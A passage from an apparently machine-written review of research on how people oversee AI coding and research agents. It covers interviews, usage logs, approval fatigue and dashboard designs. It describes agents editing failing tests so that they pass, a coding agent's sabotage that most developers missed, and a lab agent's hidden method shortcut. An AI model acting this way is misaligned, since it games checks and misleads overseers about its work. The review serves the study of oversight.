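| "All tests pass, 1 test edited" | Test program and file history | Whether the edit was justified |
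| "Test order charged the right total" | The shop's checkout | Whether other orders work |

The first label establishes little, but it would still be worth showing because it shows the owner that the agent is free. It should not be green. The other three replace a general claim of success with something the owner can check, and the third draws attention to the edit that most needs review.

For the price agent, a line such as "one price comes from a saved copy dated last year" may help more than five check marks, because it identifies what to check. None of these experiments tested labels like this, though. The third Magentic-UI study did give users more specific information and links to the evidence, but they caught no more wrong answers than before.

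## Interviews, field use and product design

In the experiments, researchers chose the tasks and displays, and participants often knew they were supposed to look for an agent's mistakes. Interviews and usage records cover people doing their own work with their own tools. These sources show which jobs people hand over to agents, where people look while an agent runs, and what they build for themselves when a product lacks something. They are poor evidence of whether these practices catch errors, because nobody knows how many errors the agents made.

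### How developers say they oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

- Setting limits beforehand. Some listed things the agent must never delete, or maintained a file of instructions about the project. Others left every setting at its default.
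- Planning with the agent. They revised its plan, split the job into small pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves.
- Watching live. They read the log or the agent's reasoning and stopped it if it went off track.
- Reviewing afterwards. They read the changed code, ran tests and asked for corrections.

The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so the four-part division comes partly from their questions.

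Hardly any developers watched their agents work live, and those who did mostly skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because developers gave agents small jobs that finished quickly. Developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent mid-run often failed, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. This fits the ParallelPilot experiment, where people noticed much more but felt little more in control.

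Developers talked most about reviewing. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Each correction also meant another full review, since the agent might have changed something elsewhere. To keep up, developers used four shortcuts, all of which could have misled the shop owner:

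| Shortcut | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Check the plan instead of the work | The agent did what it planned | The plan says nothing about editing a test |
| Accept code that passes its tests | The tests are right | The agent rewrote the test that failed |
| Skim the summary and the changes | Serious problems stand out | The edited test is one line among hundreds |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The agent knows better | An owner who can't read code accepts any explanation |

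One developer also gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. Comparing results helps catch random mistakes, but it can miss a wrong assumption that both agents make.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Relying on tests is the easiest shortcut to defend. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. But people would then have to check the tests instead, and the approach fails if the agent can edit them. The interviews don't show how often any shortcut let an error through.

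### Waiting is a stage of its own

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes. The developers then drew diagrams of how they had supervised. From the drawings and recordings, the researchers reworked Sheridan's five functions into seven stages:

| Stage | What the developer does | Change from Sheridan |
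|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and success criteria | Includes the first instructions, since the agent can act on the plan directly |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning and watches its actions | Little change |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | New |
| Review | Inspects the code, runs tests, tries the feature | Separate from monitoring |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Covers corrections only |
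| Manual fix | Makes the correction by hand | Separate from other ways of intervening |
| Update assets | Saves lessons in files that guide later runs | Replaces learning that stayed in the supervisor's head |

The separate review stage fills the gap in Sheridan's list. Waiting matters most for display design. While they waited, some developers planned the next job, and one sometimes watched YouTube. Someone whose attention is elsewhere needs a cue to come back and a way to catch up, much more than an operator who stays at the control panel does.

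Park and colleagues then used the stages to analyse 102 Reddit threads about coding agents, with nearly 13,000 comments. In the first 30 threads they tagged 1,114 passages, of which 366 were about reviewing and only 73 about monitoring. How often people write about an activity doesn't necessarily reflect how often they do it, and the researchers had picked threads with many passages to tag. Still, the five-to-one ratio is consistent with what the 17 developers said in interviews.

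Some commenters used software for part of the monitoring. One used agents to detect other agents that had hung. Another had built a relay between Claude and Codex that paused and alerted its owner whenever something odd happened. A third had a command that saved the current work and next steps to a file, as a reminder for later. Others kept some work for themselves, including one who periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent "just to keep the map in my head". These are the commenters' own ways of dealing with three problems from the older research: noticing when something goes wrong, catching up on the work and losing skills.

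The seven stages may partly reflect the study's design, because the researchers explained Sheridan's framework before the developers drew their diagrams. Forty minutes is also little time to observe how people handle an agent that runs for hours.

### Makeshift control rooms

Before building ParallelPilot, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers in their own organisation at Microsoft. Eight usually ran three coding sessions at once. This figure is not typical, because the invitation asked for people with extensive experience of running more than two. Most interviewees had begun running agents in parallel to fill the time spent waiting for the first one.

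Ten of the 14 people kept every session in view by splitting the screen, stacking terminal windows, or putting one large session beside several small ones. The other four gave each agent the full screen and switched between them. Split windows were often too small to show detail, and with every arrangement, people missed updates when they turned away even briefly. Two people watched for the small spinner in a terminal's tab to stop, but a stopped spinner can mean either that the job is finished or that the agent is waiting for an answer.

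These developers stepped in when the agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took too long. One deployment, for example, should have taken two or three minutes and was still running after ten. The developers most often missed questions and errors, the two signals that needed an immediate response. Some discovered only by chance that an agent had been waiting for them.

Developers also lost track of the work when they switched between sessions. One came back to a window and could not remember or find what they had asked for there. Seven kept text files of decisions and results, which they read themselves and gave to the next session. Another developer found long logs "overwhelming" and asked agents for short summaries instead.

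The interviewees had built status displays and logs by hand, which is good evidence that chat windows alone did not meet their needs. It is weaker evidence for ParallelPilot, because Long and colleagues designed the tool around these interviews.

### Status marks that became unnecessary

Oskar Groth, who runs a Mac software company alone, used conversation titles as a status display (Groth, 2026, *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*). Each title in the app's sidebar began with a symbol for the kind of work, such as an insect for a bug. A coloured circle showed whether the agent needed Groth. Green meant a change was ready for a decision, yellow that the agent needed input, and red that it was stuck.

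Groth later dropped the status circles because the Claude app already showed the state of each conversation, but kept the symbols that showed the kind of work. Nothing in the account suggests that the circles had failed.

The larger change was that Groth stopped checking most conversations. In each area of the business, an "orchestrator" agent now hands out work, follows it up and brings back questions. Another agent above the orchestrators sends Groth a digest each morning. Groth first tried this in Codex, but still had to open individual conversations often. It worked much better after a move to Claude, and Groth credits the new model, Opus 5.5. The app changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Groth's experience does suggest that the same interface may work well or badly depending on the agents behind it.

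One of Groth's products had 662 pull requests merged in five days, or about 132 a day. Reviewing each one for three minutes would take Groth more than six and a half hours a day, before any work on the company's other products. Fresh agents review changes before they are merged. Groth therefore depends on the orchestrators to pass on what matters, and the article doesn't report what the orchestrators leave out.

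### When people want to be consulted

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worries were subtle bugs that get through review (13 people) and losing their own understanding of the code (12). Milestone check-ins help with the second worry only if users read the agent's work during them.

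The survey led to Hedwig, a coding agent that learns when to ask. It records which actions the developer approves, rejects or corrects. After several approvals for changes to one file, it asks less often about similar changes there, and after rejections it asks more often. Developers can also set fixed rules, such as never writing to a particular folder.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with invented approval histories, not with people. For a cautious developer, Hedwig asked six questions over 11 file changes, including all four that a judging model rated as necessary. Claude Code, given the same preferences in an instruction file, asked only two of those four and no others. For a permissive developer, the judging model rated no questions as necessary. Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none.

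Learning from approvals works only if users review what they approve. In the test, Hedwig inferred from an approval rate of 90% or more that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. In Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts. An agent that learned from those approvals could interpret them as trust even when users had not read the prompts.

### Approval fatigue

Users could be paying attention and still approve 97% of prompts, the rate reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who rejected only those would approve 99.9%.

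The same article reports an experiment that provides a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

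Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but five out of six testers missed the command even early in a session. They may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve", or cared little about a test project that wasn't theirs. Long and colleagues cite a study in which the cause was clearer. Of more than 100 developers, 94% missed sabotage by a coding agent, mostly because they barely reviewed the code.

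The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. People might have read each prompt more carefully if they had seen fewer, but the experiment didn't test that.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm. Anthropic published all these results to explain a change to its own product. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant confirmation does not keep people safe, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

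Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that users think more about what the agent should do next than about whether to allow a single command. But plans come up less often, and users may reject one only because they prefer another approach. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that users can spot faulty plans, which people did poorly in the laboratory.

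### What usage records can and can't show

Anthropic's autonomy study, which found that experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often, also used Claude to classify why users interrupted. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which is a reason to show users how long an agent has gone without progress. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone, so an interruption does not always mean that something went wrong.

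People were less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's general programming service, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It is therefore more important for users to notice an agent's questions when the task is harder.

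These records show clicks and messages but not attention, so a user who watches for half an hour and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who isn't watching. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better agents would explain both trends, but interventions could also have fallen because people had stopped checking.

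Product settings also affect what the records show. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Before then, users had to choose to run without manual approval. A later rise in automatic approval would partly reflect the new default, so it would be weaker evidence of users' trust.

### What current products assume

Claude Code keeps the conversation central and is designed to interrupt it less. In auto mode, a second model examines each tool call and lets safe ones proceed. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user in the conversation. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the product returns to manual approval. According to Groth, the Claude app also lists threads with the state of each. Anthropic has added projects in which one thread coordinates several parallel ones.

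OpenAI's agent mode in ChatGPT likewise starts from a chat. In the launch announcement, the company promised that the agent would ask permission before consequential actions, and that users could interrupt it, take over its browser or stop it at any time. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) quote OpenAI's assurance that "you're always in control" and object that a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it.

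AgentGUI, from Zhao and colleagues, has users start a task from the office dashboard by choosing an empty desk and typing a request.

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents report their state, includes a sample dashboard that ranks agents by how much attention they need. An agent that has stopped responding comes first, with its last known task marked as out of date. Each row shows the time since the agent's last signal, and a separate stream lists recent changes, newest first. The ranking would keep the shop's invoice agent near the top of the table until the owner dealt with it, however many new events arrived. The out-of-date label would also help with agents that stop updating their own status.

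These designs all aim to keep routine work in the background and bring exceptions to the user. They differ on whether to start from a conversation or an overview. None of the descriptions includes evidence that the chosen arrangement works better than another, apart from the tests of auto mode, which measured safety rather than users' understanding. Passi and Singh argue that many standard features, such as scrolling logs, show what is easy to display rather than what a user needs to notice. Passi also co-wrote the interview study of 17 developers and the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the three works' views on this point are not independent.

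### Evidence from other users

Most of the people in these studies are experienced programmers, and many work for Microsoft. They can read code, usually have tests to run, and often have generous access to AI tools. Anthropic's much larger dataset is also weighted toward software engineering, which accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on its general programming service.

In Anthropic's study of expertise, people in software jobs had a verified success in 34% of the Claude Code sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else. Knowledge of the task mattered more. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of apparent novices gave up without having produced any code, compared with 5% to 7% of other users. But "verified" could mean either that tests had passed or that the user had said the work was good, so the shop's discount repair might count as a success.

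*Atlas* (2026) surveyed 14 researchers before testing a new display. Five said their agents typically ran for four hours or more. Six rated their understanding of why an agent made its decisions at 3 or lower out of 7, and five often or always felt unsure whether the output addressed their research goal. The group was unusually expert, since all of them already used research agents and six had built one.

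*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) follows one academic's agents over 306 days. The main agent's log holds 15,220 messages in the user's role, about 50 a day, though software may have sent some of them. The agent wrote 2.9 messages per user-role message up to late May and 3.8 afterwards. Its folder of saved notes grew from 502 files in May to 1,627 in December. With growth like this, a record meant to help someone catch up can become too long to read.

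A few field trials tested displays with people outside software development:

- Cocoa lets a researcher and an agent share an editable plan and divide its steps between them. In a laboratory comparison, 16 researchers found it easier to steer than a chat and no harder to use, according to the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school. Seven others then used it in their own research for a week and found it most helpful for finding and combining literature.
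- DoubleAgents helps event organisers coordinate their work. Long and colleagues report that its monitoring features saved time and reduced reviewing in week-long trials.
- In a six-week trial of three research agents running at once, also described by Long and colleagues, users could not manage the amount of information. The researchers responded by sorting the traces into categories.

These trials, which lasted one week or six weeks, show whether people keep using a tool in real work after the novelty fades. But they had few users, and the reports include no count of the errors users missed.

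The most detailed account of checking comes from Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a biology laboratory, where a team was testing how well agents do ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare the movements of fruit flies with a light on and off. It used one fly to stand for the whole group instead of averaging the speed of each fly and then averaging across the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed. The team found the shortcut only by examining how the agent had worked.

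For another task, the lead researcher used a simple graph of a fly's left and right front legs. In a walking fly they move alternately, so the researcher would see at a glance that something was wrong if the two lines rose and fell together. Passi and Singh want displays to show more cues like this, chosen because they matter to the method. But the graph can still look right when every label is attached to the wrong video frame, which can happen if an agent mixes up programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one.

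The shop owner could use a similar cue to check the discount repair. If the bug agent's card showed a sample order of $50 with a $5 discount code, a total of $45 would be right, and $40 would mean that the checkout still applied the discount twice. The owner could do this without reading the software's code, but it would not reveal faults that affect only other kinds of orders.
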